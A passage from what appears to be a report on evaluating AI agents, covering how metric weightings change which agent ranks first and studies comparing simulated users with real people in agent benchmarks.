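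Rewording the labelling instructions had a much larger effect. When only the instructions changed, an average of 47% of the pairs swapped places, compared with 19% for a change of metric. Unrelated rankings would differ on 50%. The four models are close enough that part of this is noise, and the researchers give no margin of error. Still, the result suggests that when scoring a user's wishes, the definition of "quiet" deserves at least as much attention as the formula that combines quiet with price.

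### Mapping the winner over all weights

Trying only a few sets of weights can miss ones that change which option wins, but with two criteria an evaluator can check them all. Suppose three options have degrees of satisfaction of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), and the first criterion has weight w. Their weighted scores are w, 1 − w and 0.6. The first option wins when w is above 0.6, the second wins when w is below 0.4, and the third, a compromise, wins in between. They therefore win for 40%, 40% and 20% of the possible weights.

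For any two agents, there is a simple formula for the point at which the order changes. If one agent leads by a on some criteria and trails by b on the rest, it stays ahead as long as the rest have less than this share of the weight:

a ÷ (a + b)

In *RubricAtlas*, Claude leads GLM-5.3 by 3.1 points on differentiating questions and trails by 0.3 on consensus questions. Claude should stay ahead until consensus questions have about 91% of the weight, which explains why only the most extreme weighting changed the leader. If an agent leads on one type of question and doesn't trail on the other, as under Pareto dominance, no weighting can put it behind.

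The published scores in *FinTrace* allow a similar map. If the two efficiency metrics split one part of the weight equally and the other seven metrics split the rest, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first until efficiency has about 79% of the weight, GPT-5.4 from there to about 95%, and Qwen-3.5-9B above that. Efficiency's actual share is 22%, so no reasonable change of this kind would alter which model ranks first.

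With more criteria, an evaluator can draw thousands of random sets of weights and count how often each agent wins. The hotel example is small enough to work out exactly. If every set of weights on the four wishes is equally likely, agent B wins for 72% of them, agent A for 22% and agent C for 6%. Agent B does well because it meets three of the four wishes.

These shares are fractions of the possible weight combinations, not of users. This traveller cares most about quiet and is better off with agent A, even though agent B wins for most weights. If the evaluator knows only that quiet has more than 40% of the weight, agent B never wins, while agent A wins for 74% of the remaining combinations and agent C for 26%. A map like this is most useful for choosing which question to ask the user next. It assumes a weighted sum and fixed scales, so it can't show a reversal caused by a different combination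 rule.

### Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

The results from *ACCORD* and *GAUGE* depend on simulated users. If the simulated users behave differently from people, the scores could change as much as they would under a new metric.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent, GPT-4o handling requests to an online shop, with different users. Its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which of four models simulated the user. The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete 18 of the tasks, three for each possible number of successes (zero to five) in five simulated runs. The simulated success rate on these tasks was therefore 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

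The two averages are close only because larger errors cancel out. On tasks where the agent always failed with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated user, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. The average error over the six simulated success rates was 15.1 points. Some of this error would occur even with a perfect simulator, because Seshadri and colleagues selected the tasks by their results in the same five runs. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and the task will look impossible.

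The error in the simulated results also depended on who the real users were. It averaged 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6%. A benchmark with one kind of simulated user would not show this gap in success rates, even though it is larger than the effect of switching the simulator.

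*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. Each simulator was scored from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, its ratings and the agent's success rate matched those seen with real people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Simulators tended to give complete information early. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people were more likely to object. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

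Simulated users were also too generous. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did by 18% of the rating scale. Zhou and colleagues also found that the automatic check for task success was largely unrelated to the quality perceived by people who had used the agent themselves, which supports the result from GAUGE.

A simulator that reveals every preference unprompted could hide the advantage of an agent that asks good questions. *ACCORD* tries to prevent this by instructing its simulated users to reveal a preference only under set conditions, and a second model checks each reply. But when the agent mentioned the feature that should have triggered a new preference, the simulated user revealed the preference only 78% of the time in shopping and 75% in travel. Simulator errors may therefore explain some of the low scores on triggered preferences. These errors also lower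 scores most for agents that show users many features, which could make good and bad agents look more alike.

Some evidence suggests that changing the simulator affects rankings less than scores. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the simulated user in their test with deliberately broken agents, average success on the same tasks fell from 32% to 21%. In the full test with 25 agents, the supervisor's ranking matched the ranking by task success about equally well with either simulator, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.93.

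But both of those simulators are language models and may share faults. Neither of the studies with real users compared several agents, so they can't show whether people and simulators would rank agents in the same order. Such a test would need roughly 400 conversations with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two agents that each succeed about half the time.
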